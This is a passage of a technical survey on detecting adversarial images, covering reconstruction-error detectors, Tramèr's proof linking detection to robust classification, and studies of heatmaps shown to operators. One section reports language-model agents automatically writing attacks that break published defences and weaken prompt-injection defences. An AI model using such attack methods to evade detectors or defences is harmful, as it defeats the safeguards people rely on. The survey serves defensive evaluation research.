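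Combining detectors also increases false positives on clean images. If three detectors each have a false positive rate of 5% and make their errors independently, flagging an image whenever any of them does gives a combined rate of 14.3%. Keeping the combined rate at 5% requires a stricter threshold for each detector, which loses some of the improvement in detection.

### Does reconstruction error resist better?

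None of the ten detectors used a neural generative model, but Carlini and Wagner did test what is essentially a linear autoencoder, using PCA to compress each image and map it back to pixels before classification. The classifier was no harder to fool than an ordinary one. MagNet later increased the image change an attacker needed on CIFAR-10 by about 50%, while dropout uncertainty had increased it fivefold. Reconstruction has no obvious advantage in this comparison, which is rough because the classifiers and attacks differed.

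More recent evidence comes from detectors of AI-generated images. For these, a low reconstruction error is the warning sign, because a generative model tends to rebuild its own images more accurately than real photographs:

| Task | Low error suggests | High error suggests | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding adversarial examples | A clean image | An attack | Fool the classifier and keep the error low |
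| Finding AI-generated images | A generated image | A real photograph | Raise the error of a generated image |

Demchenko and colleagues attacked three such detectors using 300 generated images and 100 real ones. One attack moved the autoencoder's code as far as possible from its original value, and the other directly increased the distance between the image and its reconstruction. AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or below with perturbations of 3/255 or 4/255.

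That result applies poorly to adversarial examples because the attack only had to make the images harder to rebuild, which would trigger an alarm in a detector like MagNet. Part of the experiment even supports the manifold argument. One detector's optional score measures how well a diffusion model can denoise the image's code. In a test on 100 images, this score performed close to chance on unaltered images and improved as the attack grew stronger, apparently because the attack moved the images off the manifold.

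Jiang and colleagues' results are more relevant because their attack pushed the error in both directions. They tested DIRE, LaRE² (which measures a one-step denoising error in a compressed space) and AEROBLADE (which uses only an autoencoder) on images from four generators, with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images for each. A 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy to nearly 0% in every case, so it made real photographs look generated and generated images look real. AEROBLADE compares the error directly with a threshold, so the attack must have lowered the error on real photographs. DIRE and LaRE² pass their errors to a trained classifier, which the attack might have fooled by changing the pattern of the errors rather than their size.

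An attacker trying to evade a detector starts with a clean photograph whose reconstruction error is usually below the threshold, so they only have to keep it from rising above the threshold. But the same small change must also fool a classifier, which neither study required. A class-conditional detector makes this harder because the image must resemble a reconstruction of the wrong class. The two studies show that reconstruction error is easy to manipulate, but they don't show that an attacker can always do so while changing the label.

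Jiang and colleagues also transferred attacks between detectors that used different methods and different training images. Average accuracy fell to about 50%, but the detectors put every image in the same category, so the attacker could no longer choose which mistake they made.

Two common defences mostly failed. Cleaning the images with a diffusion model removed the small errors that the detectors relied on, and accuracy on unattacked images fell to between 51% and 63%. After adversarial training, DIRE's accuracy under attack was still between 0% and 3.4%. LaRE² did better, with 23% to 39% on three generators and 90% on the fourth, FLUX. Jiang and colleagues explain the difference by how much the attack changes the reconstruction error $\phi(x)$ relative to its original size:

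$$\rho(x) = \frac{\|\phi(x_{\text{adv}}) - \phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}.$$

For DIRE, $\rho$ averaged about 0.9, so the attack changed the error by almost its original size. LaRE² had lower values. This suggests measuring $\rho$ for a reconstruction detector before spending money on adversarial training.

### Attacks written by AI agents

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a person usually writes the code for an attack on an image defence, and an optimiser then finds the adversarial examples with little compute. AI agents have since taken over some of the person's work.

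*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave language-model agents the code of 51 published defences and 24 simplified ones written as teaching exercises. The defences included detectors, classifiers with adversarial training, and methods that clean the image. The agent had to produce 1,000 altered images within a standard budget, and a defence counted as broken if its accuracy on them fell below half its accuracy on clean images. Some defences may be too robust for any attack to break, so the highest possible score is probably below 100%.

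Their agent had to run the defence as a function, make that function differentiable, try FGSM, and then extend FGSM to a many-step attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed the first of these four stages for 31 of the 51 published defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, or about 21%. Old software was a major obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow.

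In the version they published a few months later, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, while an ensemble of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the teaching exercises. Agents have improved considerably since then, so these figures probably understate what they can do now. In work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and *Locks Tested Without Burglars* used coding assistants to weaken three defences against prompt injection.

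In the first version of the benchmark, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so ten attempts with the most expensive model would have cost less than $40. A detector's designers can therefore afford to run an agent against it before publishing, and attackers can afford to run one too. A successful break is easy to confirm by running the altered images through the classifier and the detector and checking that the alterations stay within the allowed size. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that a defence is robust, because the agent may never have got as far as a gradient attack. For 29 of the 51 published defences, the agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet never obtained the differentiable version it needed for one.

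## Checking a detection claim against robust classification results

A reader can check some detection claims against robust classification results, without attacking the detector. Suppose a paper claims that its classifier and detector together handle 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when an attacker may change every value by up to 8/255. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this is equivalent, apart from computing time, to claiming a classifier that keeps 90% accuracy at 4/255. Specialists would doubt such a classifier, because the best one of 2022 trained without outside data managed about 79%. The detection claim therefore warrants similar doubt, even though flagging an attack seems easier than classifying the attacked image correctly.

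### From a detector to a classifier

Let $f$ be a classifier with a detector attached. It answers with a label or with $\bot$, which means that it rejects the input. Its robust risk with detection is the share of clean images $x$, with true label $y$, on which it can fail:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big\{f(x) \ne y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\big\}\right].$$

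The system fails if it mislabels or rejects the clean image, or if it accepts and mislabels any altered image $\hat{x}$ within distance $\epsilon$ of the clean one. Because rejecting a clean image counts as a failure, a system can't do well by rejecting everything.

The theorem states that if this risk is $\beta$, one can build an ordinary classifier $g$, which has no option to reject, whose robust risk at distance $\epsilon/2$ is at most $\beta$. It works like this:

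1. Run $f$ on the incoming image $\hat{x}$. If $f$ gives a label, use it.
2. If $f$ rejects the image, search every image within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that $f$ accepts.
3. Use the label that $f$ gives to that image. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose inputs lie on a line, with a clean cat at 0 and $\epsilon = 8$. The detector accepts inputs from −3 to 3 as "cat" and inputs beyond 10 as "dog", and rejects the rest. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches within 4 of the input, from 0 to 8, where the only accepted inputs are cats, and answers "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 7, the search runs from 3 to 11 and may find a dog. The classifier's guarantee therefore covers only half the detector's distance.

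The proof uses the same steps. Suppose $f$ is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$, and an attacker moves $x$ to $\hat{x}$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away.

- If $f$ accepts $\hat{x}$, it must give the right label, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
- If $f$ rejects $\hat{x}$, the search can't come back empty. The clean image $x$ is itself within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, and $f$ accepts it.
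- The search may find some other image $x'$ first. By the triangle inequality, $d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$, so $f$ must label $x'$ correctly too.

So $g$ fails only on images where $f$ also fails, and its failure rate can't be higher.

The search makes $g$ slow. With a search radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, which gives about $10^{2931}$ candidates. A gradient search would be much faster but might miss the accepted images.

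Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips two bits of 000, the receiver might get 110, which isn't a valid message, so the receiver knows there was an error. But choosing the nearest valid message would give 111, which is wrong. The code can therefore detect two errors but correct only one. A clean image corresponds to a valid message, and the attack corresponds to the noise.

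Limits on classifiers that hold regardless of computing power also carry over to detectors. If every accurate classifier for some task must have a robust risk of at least $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$, every accurate detector must have at least that risk at $2\epsilon$. (The paper prints $\epsilon/2$ here, which doesn't follow from the theorem and is probably a slip.)

### From a classifier to a detector

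Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ gives a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an input if the classifier assigns a different label to any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it. If an attacker could move a cat image by $\epsilon$ and still have it accepted as a dog, the classifier would have to label every image within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered one "dog", including the midpoint between the altered image and the original. But the midpoint is also within $\epsilon/2$ of the original, so the classifier would not be robust there.

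Tramèr states this result for any distance measure, but the proof requires a midpoint between any two images. A midpoint always exists under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but not always under ℓ0. For example, if an attacker changes three pixels, no image differs from both the original and the altered image by at most one and a half pixels.

The resulting detector also rejects many clean images. Its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. For example, a classifier with 74% robust accuracy at 8/255 would give a detector that works at 16/255 but rejects or mislabels 26% of clean images.

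Results for certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, fit the factor of two well. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr compared a classifier with 39% certified accuracy at 4/255 to a detector with 37% at 8/255. With the classifier at 8/255 and the detector at 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%.

### Doing the calculation

A paper rarely reports the robust risk with detection, but a reader can bound it from three more common numbers:

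$$\text{claimed robust accuracy} \ \ge\ 100\% - (\text{false positive rate} + \text{false negative rate} + \text{clean error}).$$

The false negative rate is 100% minus the detection rate, and the clean error is the share of clean images that the classifier mislabels. These two rates and the false positive rate must come from the same system at one threshold, and the evaluation must state the attack's perturbation limit $\epsilon$. The reader can then compare the detector's implied robust accuracy with that of the best robust classifier for the same dataset and norm at $\epsilon/2$. If the detector's is higher, either it implies an unreported breakthrough in robust classification or the attack used to test it was too weak.

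The sum counts an image twice if it fails in two ways, so the real claim may be stronger than the calculated one. If a paper reports the undetected rate, that can replace the false negative rate, but an AUROC alone isn't enough for the calculation.

Tramèr checks a feature-statistics detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021. On CIFAR-10, against detector-aware attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 4, it had a false positive rate of 20%, a false negative rate of at most 19% and a clean error of 5%. These total 44%, so the claimed robust accuracy is at least 56%. The best classifier he knew of at an ℓ2 distance of 2 reached 10% robust accuracy. The designers had tested an adaptive attack, but this gap suggests that much stronger attacks are possible.

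The same detector's MNIST result looks even less plausible. The claimed miss rate is at most 5% for attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can often replace a 4 with a clean image of a 9, and no detector could tell that the image had been replaced.

### The survey of 14 detectors

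Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than any he knew of. The table shows nine of the 14. The last two columns give the detector's claimed robust accuracy, which is a minimum, and the accuracy that the best classifier of the time achieved at half the distance.

| Detector | Family | Dataset and budget | Claimed | Best classifier at half the budget |
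|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Feature statistics | MNIST, ℓ2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and dropout | Feature statistics and uncertainty | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| ADA | Feature statistics | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| NIC | Feature statistics | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Feature statistics | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| GAT | Trained detectors, one per class | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
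| Deep Bayes | Generative classifier | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Feature squeezing | Predictions | ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | Predictions | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

ADA exceeded the best classifier by 45 points and kernel density by seven, while two of the detectors not shown exceeded it by four or fewer. Ordinary progress in classification could close the smaller gaps. The larger gaps were stronger signs that a detection claim was wrong, and stronger attacks did break LID and deep Bayes.

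The check also works on reconstruction detectors. MagNet handled 86.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and every FGSM example with a budget of 0.05, or about 12.8/255. That implies a classifier with 86.8% robust accuracy at half that budget, 6.4/255, while the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79% at the easier distance of 4/255. A reader with these figures would have had good reason to expect the attacks that broke MagNet. The capsule detector with three rules does not look suspicious by this check. Its 5% false positive rate and 28.9% undetected rate at 8/255 leave about 66% before subtracting any clean error, well below 79%.

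### Redoing a row with current records

The top classifier on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, has an accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best known result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed that classifier first in June 2026.

The claim for the Mahalanobis detector was at least 81% at 20/255, which has to be compared with a classifier's result at 10/255. The leaderboard has no figures for that budget, but its best result at 8/255 is 73.71%. An attacker allowed 10/255 can do everything an attacker allowed 8/255 can, so none of the leaderboard's classifiers can exceed 73.71% at 10/255. The claim is therefore still at least seven points too high, compared with 22 points in 2022.

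*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names a different model as the most robust, with 75.28%, but that figure comes from AutoAttack alone. RobustBench lists the same model at 73.10% because an attack adapted to its design reduced its accuracy further. The right record for comparison is therefore the one in the "best known" column.

Generative models contributed a good deal to the record. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the record-setting classifier on attacked versions of hundreds of millions of synthetic CIFAR-10 images. A smaller classifier trained only on synthetic images still reached 71.7%.

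They predict that accuracy will level off near 90% regardless of training compute. Human accuracy seems to level off at about the same point. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that the classifier got wrong, and the researchers judged from their answers that 727 no longer clearly showed the original class. If people labeled all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%. This is a rough estimate from very few people, but it gives the check a fixed reference point. A detector that claimed 95% on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 would imply a classifier that is more accurate than people at 8/255.

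### What the check can't settle

This check can expose a claim that is too good to be true, but a detector that passes it may still be worthless. *The Odds are Odd* passed because it claimed 66% where the best classifier had 79%, yet logit matching defeated its detector completely.

A detector that fails the check might still be sound, because the slow classifier might exist. Tramèr doubts that computing power alone would produce one. He cites a proof that, for one artificial task, a more robust classifier needs more data, regardless of computing power. He notes that adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new images.

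There is some evidence on the other side. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. Their proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and an artificial task with many valid answers, so it is weak evidence about labelling photographs. RobustBench results can't settle the question, because the benchmark's rules exclude classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each input, as the theorem's classifier does. HyperAI's *Adversarial Defense On Cifar 10* lists a classifier built from a diffusion model at 75.67%, but doesn't state the attack's budget. If that budget was 8/255, the model is only about two points above RobustBench's record.

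The theorem also assumes that the defender fixes the model before the attack. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied defenders who may both reject inputs and retrain on the unlabelled test images, including attacked ones. In theory, this combination tolerates changes three times as large as retraining alone does, although their method may fail to find a suitable model. They reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the same distance. For a system that can reject inputs, the fairer comparison is a classifier at 4/255, where the 79% is higher than their 73.9%.

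The theorem doesn't cover some attacks. The usual measure of an adversarial patch is the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, which doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the proof fails. If the attacker's changes have no limit, there is no distance to halve. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a batch test such as USAD, which doesn't decide which images to reject.

The theorem covers the worst attack within the budget, so it doesn't rule out a detector that catches 99% of PGD examples from attackers who don't know about it, even if no classifier comes close to the implied accuracy. Many of the papers in the survey had measured detection only against such attackers, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case. For those papers, a failed check shows that the result can't be extended to informed attackers, but the measured detection rates may still be correct.

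## What an alarm shows a person, and whether that costs accuracy

A detector's alarm can show a person up to three things: a calibrated measure of how rare such a score is among clean images, the part of the image that looks wrong, and what the image should have looked like if the classifier's label were right. The third is the most informative because a person can compare it with the image itself. People who use anomaly detectors tend to want more than the number. In interviews for *PIXAL* (2022), no analyst felt comfortable reporting a detector's output without inspecting it first.

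### One image, five detectors

In the earlier example, a classifier labels a cat "dog" with a probability of 0.99. If 400 of 1,000 clean images (invented numbers) have a top probability at least that high, a detector that flags low confidence raises no alarm and gives a person no other information about the image.

A Mahalanobis detector might flag an image because only 4 of 1,000 clean images have features at least as far from the nearest class. If one in 10,000 inputs is an attack and a threshold at that distance catches 90% of attacks, only about 2% of alarms are real, but an operator could easily misread the 4-in-1,000 figure as a 99.6% chance of an attack.

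Feature statistics can also show which part of an image triggered the alarm if the detector computes them separately for each part. *Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images* (2023) drew heatmaps this way for images with visible defects. Some heatmaps had false bright spots at the borders and corners. Unlike the real defects, these spots tended to differ from one component of the score to another, so adding the components together made the false spots hard to see.

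An autoencoder that doesn't know the label rebuilds the cat as a slightly blurred cat. Its residual map shows the difference at each pixel, $m_i = |x_i - r_i|$, where $r$ is the rebuilt image. The map works well for a scratch on a machine part, but an attack with an ℓ∞ budget spreads over the whole image. In the earlier example, where the autoencoder's typical ℓ2 error was 4, the error rose only to about 4.4 when the autoencoder removed an entire 8/255 attack, so the map would be about a tenth brighter on average. A person would mostly see fur and outlines, which are hard to rebuild in any photograph.

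When an attack makes a model label a cat as a dog, a detector that rebuilds the image as a dog gives a more useful residual map, with bright areas around the ears and muzzle. These areas show where the picture conflicts with the label, but not which pixels the attacker changed. MirrorCheck instead generates a new image of a dog from the model's caption. The new image's pixels don't line up with the cat's, so there is no residual map.

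| Detector | Number | Location | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.99, an ordinary value | None | None |
| Mahalanobis distance | Exceeded by 0.4% of clean images | Only if computed for each part of the image | None |
| Autoencoder without the label | Reconstruction error | Mostly fur and outlines | A blurred cat |
| Reconstruction as "dog" | Reconstruction error | Ears and muzzle | A dog in a similar pose |
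| Image regenerated from the caption | Similarity score | None | A new picture of a dog |

An anomaly heatmap shows where the model found something odd, but not why or what kind of defect it is, according to the sample explanation in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of how people understand such displays.

A person may not need any of these displays for this cat, because people by definition still label an adversarial example correctly. The photograph and the word "dog" are enough to reveal the mistake, but they don't show whether an attack or an ordinary error caused it, and they help less with a chest X-ray or two similar breeds of dog. The person also has to act in time. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) gives the example of an altered traffic sign, which is dangerous only if the driver doesn't take control of the car quickly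 enough.

### Does readable evidence cost accuracy?

*FeatureLens* argues that making a detector easier to interpret often makes it less accurate, because simple classifiers miss complicated patterns. The history of generative detectors seems to support this. People can look at a pixel reconstruction, but pixel error caught few attacks on CIFAR-10. Later methods did better by comparing hidden features, which people can't interpret directly.

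A more basic reason to expect a trade-off is that attackers try to make their changes invisible, so a detector that responds to those changes relies on evidence people can't see. Detectors of faked images have a similar problem. *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021) limited the evidence available to such a detector by removing fine detail that people can't perceive, then showed people heatmaps from the original and modified detectors. Of 84 participants, 69 mostly chose the modified detector's heatmaps as closer to their own idea of why the image was fake. This comparison didn't test whether the heatmaps helped anyone spot a fake.

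A person can often see the mismatch in an adversarial example, such as an image that looks like a cat but is labeled "dog". A detector that tests for this mismatch can be both accurate and easy to interpret. When Qin and colleagues reconstructed MNIST digits from the predicted class instead of the whole hidden layer, the undetected rate for untargeted Carlini–Wagner attacks on their convolutional network fell from 63% to 28%. Targeted attacks showed a similar improvement. The reconstruction also became easier to interpret because it showed the digit the network had predicted.

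The benefit was much less reliable against an attacker who knew the detector. Conditioning on the class barely changed the undetected rate for targeted attacks on MNIST, and raised it from 70.5% to 87.7% for untargeted ones. On images of house numbers, conditioning made little difference even against fixed attacks. Readability and accuracy improved together only for fixed attacks on simple images. These results show that readability doesn't always reduce accuracy, but they are little evidence about photographs.

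*FeatureLens* also reports evidence against its own claim. It describes each image with 51 measurements, such as the share of its energy in the middle spatial frequencies and the directions of its edges, and gives them to a small classifier. With XGBoost, a classifier made of many small decision trees, accuracy was between 99.5% and 99.9% when the training and test attacks matched. A detector based on which hidden units were active scored between 98.1% and 98.9%. When the attacks differed, XGBoost averaged about 95% and the hidden-unit detector about 85%. But simplifying the detector by cutting the 51 measurements to 37 lowered accuracy by about 5%.

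These results come from fixed attacks. The clean class apparently included no images with harmless noise or compression, which could have changed the same measurements. The detector is also only partly readable, because an operator can learn that the edge directions were unusual but can't confirm this by looking at the photograph.

### Layer-wise autoencoders

Wójcik and colleagues made hidden features somewhat easier to read by reducing each main block of a ResNet or DenseNet to two numbers. An autoencoder for each block compressed its activations into a code of 64 numbers. One version of the detector used the complete codes. The simpler version used only each autoencoder's reconstruction error and the length of its code as a vector. For the DenseNet's four autoencoders, this meant 8 numbers instead of 256.

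This makes it possible to measure directly how much the simplification reduces detection accuracy. The table shows AUROC for the ResNet on CIFAR-10 under fixed attacks. The clean class included images with random noise.

| Detector | Final detector trained on | FGSM | Basic iterative | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete codes | Clean and attacked images | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.864 | 0.950 | 0.974 |
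| Error and code length | Clean and attacked images | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.914 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Clean and attacked images | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 | 0.898 |
| Error and code length | Clean images only | 0.972 | 0.949 | 0.782 | 0.743 | 0.773 |
| Noise test (*The Odds are Odd*) | Clean images only | 0.463 | 0.599 | 0.756 | 0.576 | 0.962 |

AUROC averaged 0.968 with the complete codes and 0.959 with two numbers per layer, across both networks, three datasets and all five attacks. It fell most for Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-100 with the DenseNet, from 0.964 to 0.883. On the same dataset with the ResNet, the two-number version detected DeepFool better, at 0.850 against 0.780 for the complete codes. Training without attacked images lowered AUROC far more than the simplification did.

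An alarm from this detector can show an operator the depth at which the activations stopped looking normal. FGSM stands out earlier in the network than the stronger attacks, so that depth might help the operator guess the type of attack. The alarm doesn't show where in the image the problem is or what should have been there.

### Sparse autoencoders in a vision-language model

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one pattern that a person can name. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses this idea in a detector called SAEgis. It adds a sparse autoencoder to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model that processes an image as a series of tokens, each representing a small part of it.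 The autoencoder has 32,768 features, with 64 active per token. The detector works as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder to rebuild activations, using 500,000 samples and no attacks.
2. Run 800 clean and 100 adversarial images through the model. Score each feature on each image by multiplying its highest activation by $\ln(1 + n)$, where $n$ is the number of image tokens on which it is active. A feature that peaks at 3 scores 9.1 if it is active on 20 tokens and 2.1 if it is active on one.
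3. Subtract each feature's average score on clean images from its average on adversarial ones, and keep the 256 features with the largest differences.
4. For a new image, count how many of these features are active on each of the image tokens $T$, and take the average:

$$N(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{i=1}^{256}\mathbf{1}\big[a_{i,t}(x) > 0\big].$$

5. Flag the image if $N(x)$ exceeds the 98th percentile for 100 other clean images, for a target false positive rate of 2%.

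Here $a_{i,t}$ is the activation of feature $i$ on token $t$. The best version averages $N(x)$ over three layers.

The experimenters compared it with two baselines. The dense baseline measures whether the model's hidden states are more like the average clean state or the average attacked state. PIP trains a classifier on the attention maps the model produces while answering an irrelevant question. The table shows results for FOA-Attack, a recent method that creates adversarial images using substitute models. Each test used 100 clean and 100 adversarial images. The paper reports precision, which lets us work out the number of false alarms. For example, 100 correct alarms at about 82% precision imply 22 false ones.

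| Features chosen on | Tested on | SAEgis: detected, false alarms | Dense baseline: detected, false alarms | PIP: detected, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 (natural images) | NIPS17 | 100, 1 | 100, 2 | 85, 2 |
| NIPS17 | Medical images | 92, 1 | 100, 4 | 84, 2 |
| LLaVA (natural images) | Medical images | 93, 2 | 100, 43 | 83, 2 |
| Medical images | NIPS17 | 100, 22 | 100, 78 | 67, 2 |
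| Medical images | LLaVA | 99, 16 | 100, 96 | 28, 2 |

SAEgis transferred much better than the dense baseline, but its false positive rate exceeded the 2% target on new datasets, rising to 16% and 22% when it moved from medical to natural images. Resetting the threshold on clean natural images would probably fix much of this.

PIP raised exactly two false alarms per 100 clean images in every test in the paper. A threshold set on different images would be unlikely to give the same rate each time, so the experimenters may have set it on the test images. If so, the comparison of false alarms unfairly favours PIP.

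SAEgis also detected new attacks when it used several layers. The experimenters chose the features using SSA-CWA, an older attack, and tested them on FOA-Attack. With only the layer that connects vision to language, SAEgis detected 37% of attacked NIPS17 images, 56% of LLaVA images and 28% of medical ones. With three layers, it detected 98%, 98% and 91%, with at most two false alarms per 100. None of the tests used an attack designed to evade SAEgis.

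The detector is harder to interpret than its design suggests, because the paper measures how much the sets of selected features overlap but never identifies what any feature represents. Many selected features were the same across all three datasets, and the two newer attacks activated almost the same features in the first vision layer. This overlap helps explain why the detector transfers well, but an operator still sees only an average count. A defender could use the same calculation to map which tokens activate the selected features, which would give a rough location.

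The sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error barely differed between clean and attacked images, unlike the error in the layer-wise method. This may be because FOA-Attack makes an image's features match those of another real image, and an autoencoder trained on real images should reconstruct such features well.

### When the picture misleads

A residual map may reveal more about the generative model than about the image. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for X-Ray Images* (2020) trained an autoencoder on X-rays of hands. For one normal hand, the reconstruction error was widespread and greatest around the joints, which are probably harder to reconstruct. For an abnormal hand, the map clearly marked metal parts in the middle finger. Someone who saw only the normal hand's map might suspect a joint problem, so it helps to show each map alongside maps from a few clean images.

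A map can also fail in the opposite way, by showing no bright area where there should be one. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (2026), which describes a factory inspection system, notes that autoencoders often copy the defect into the rebuilt image. The system shows operators a heatmap for each rejected item, and the paper says that operators often need more explanation than a score and a category.

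An attacker who controls the reconstruction error also controls the map, since both measure the same differences. Lowering the error darkens the map, and in principle an attacker could also move the error to a harmless part of the background. The attacks on detectors of AI-generated images raised the error on some images, so an attacker might use the same method to send operators many false alarms, each with a convincing map. Reconstructing from the predicted class gives some protection, because attacks on the capsule detector often had to make the image look like the target class. However, a person looking at such an image would see real evidence for the attacker's label.

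Explanations can also make a wrong label more believable. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, altered ImageNet photographs with an iterative version of FGSM and asked five people whether the network's new label was relevant to each photograph. They agreed with 22% of the labels when they saw the whole photograph and 31% when they saw only the regions that most influenced the network. In one example, the attack made the network label a jeep "ambulance", and the explanation highlighted a red cross. Stock and Cisse saw the higher agreement as a benefit because the explanation made the mistake understandable, but it could mislead someone deciding whether an alarm is real.

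### Do such displays help people?

No published study seems to have tested whether reconstructions or heatmaps help people judge an adversarial-example detector's alarms. Related experiments have had mixed results.

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, asked 160 people to guess which of two labels a classifier had given to a photograph. Some of the photographs were "natural adversarial" images, which are unaltered but still fool classifiers. Some participants also saw saliency maps, which mark the regions that influenced the classifier, or example images from the two classes. Their regression results imply these success rates for a typical participant:

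| Shown with the photograph | Classifier wrong, natural adversarial image | Classifier wrong, ordinary image | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Saliency maps | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% |

Saliency maps nearly doubled the success rate on natural adversarial images, but only to about 50%, and slightly reduced it when the classifier was right. At these rates, the maps would improve the overall success rate only if natural adversarial images made up more than about 10% of the total. Showing the maps only after an alarm could raise that share, but it might still be too low if only 2% of alarms were real.

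The best evidence for heatmaps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 48 factory workers inspected circuit boards and 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions. Everyone saw the same AI score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap.

| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
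|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps improved accuracy in both groups without slowing people down. But the radiologists became more likely to follow the AI even when it was wrong, which is what an attacker wants. Circuit boards are also an easy case for heatmaps, since a missing component has a clear location and the workers had a picture of a faultless board for comparison.

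*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, found that heatmaps helped radiologists resist bad AI advice. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the experimenters secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the AI's advice came first, the radiologists followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations without heatmaps and 17.8% with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The heatmap session came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The experimenters altered the recommendations but not the images, so the heatmaps presumably still reflected the AI's original analysis. A real adversarial example could distort both the recommendation and the heatmap.

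*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites an experiment in which explanations made people worse at identifying incorrect predictions. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) notes that most work on industrial anomaly detection has focused on models and sensors rather than on how inspectors work.

The supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability therefore rests more on argument than on measurement. Wójcik and colleagues measured how using fewer numbers affects accuracy, but nobody has measured how much it helps an operator. A direct test would give several groups the same alarms, including false ones and attacks designed to evade the detector. One group would see only the photograph and its label, and the others would also see a score, a residual map or a reconstruction. If the first group did just as well as the others, the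 extra information would not justify any loss of accuracy.
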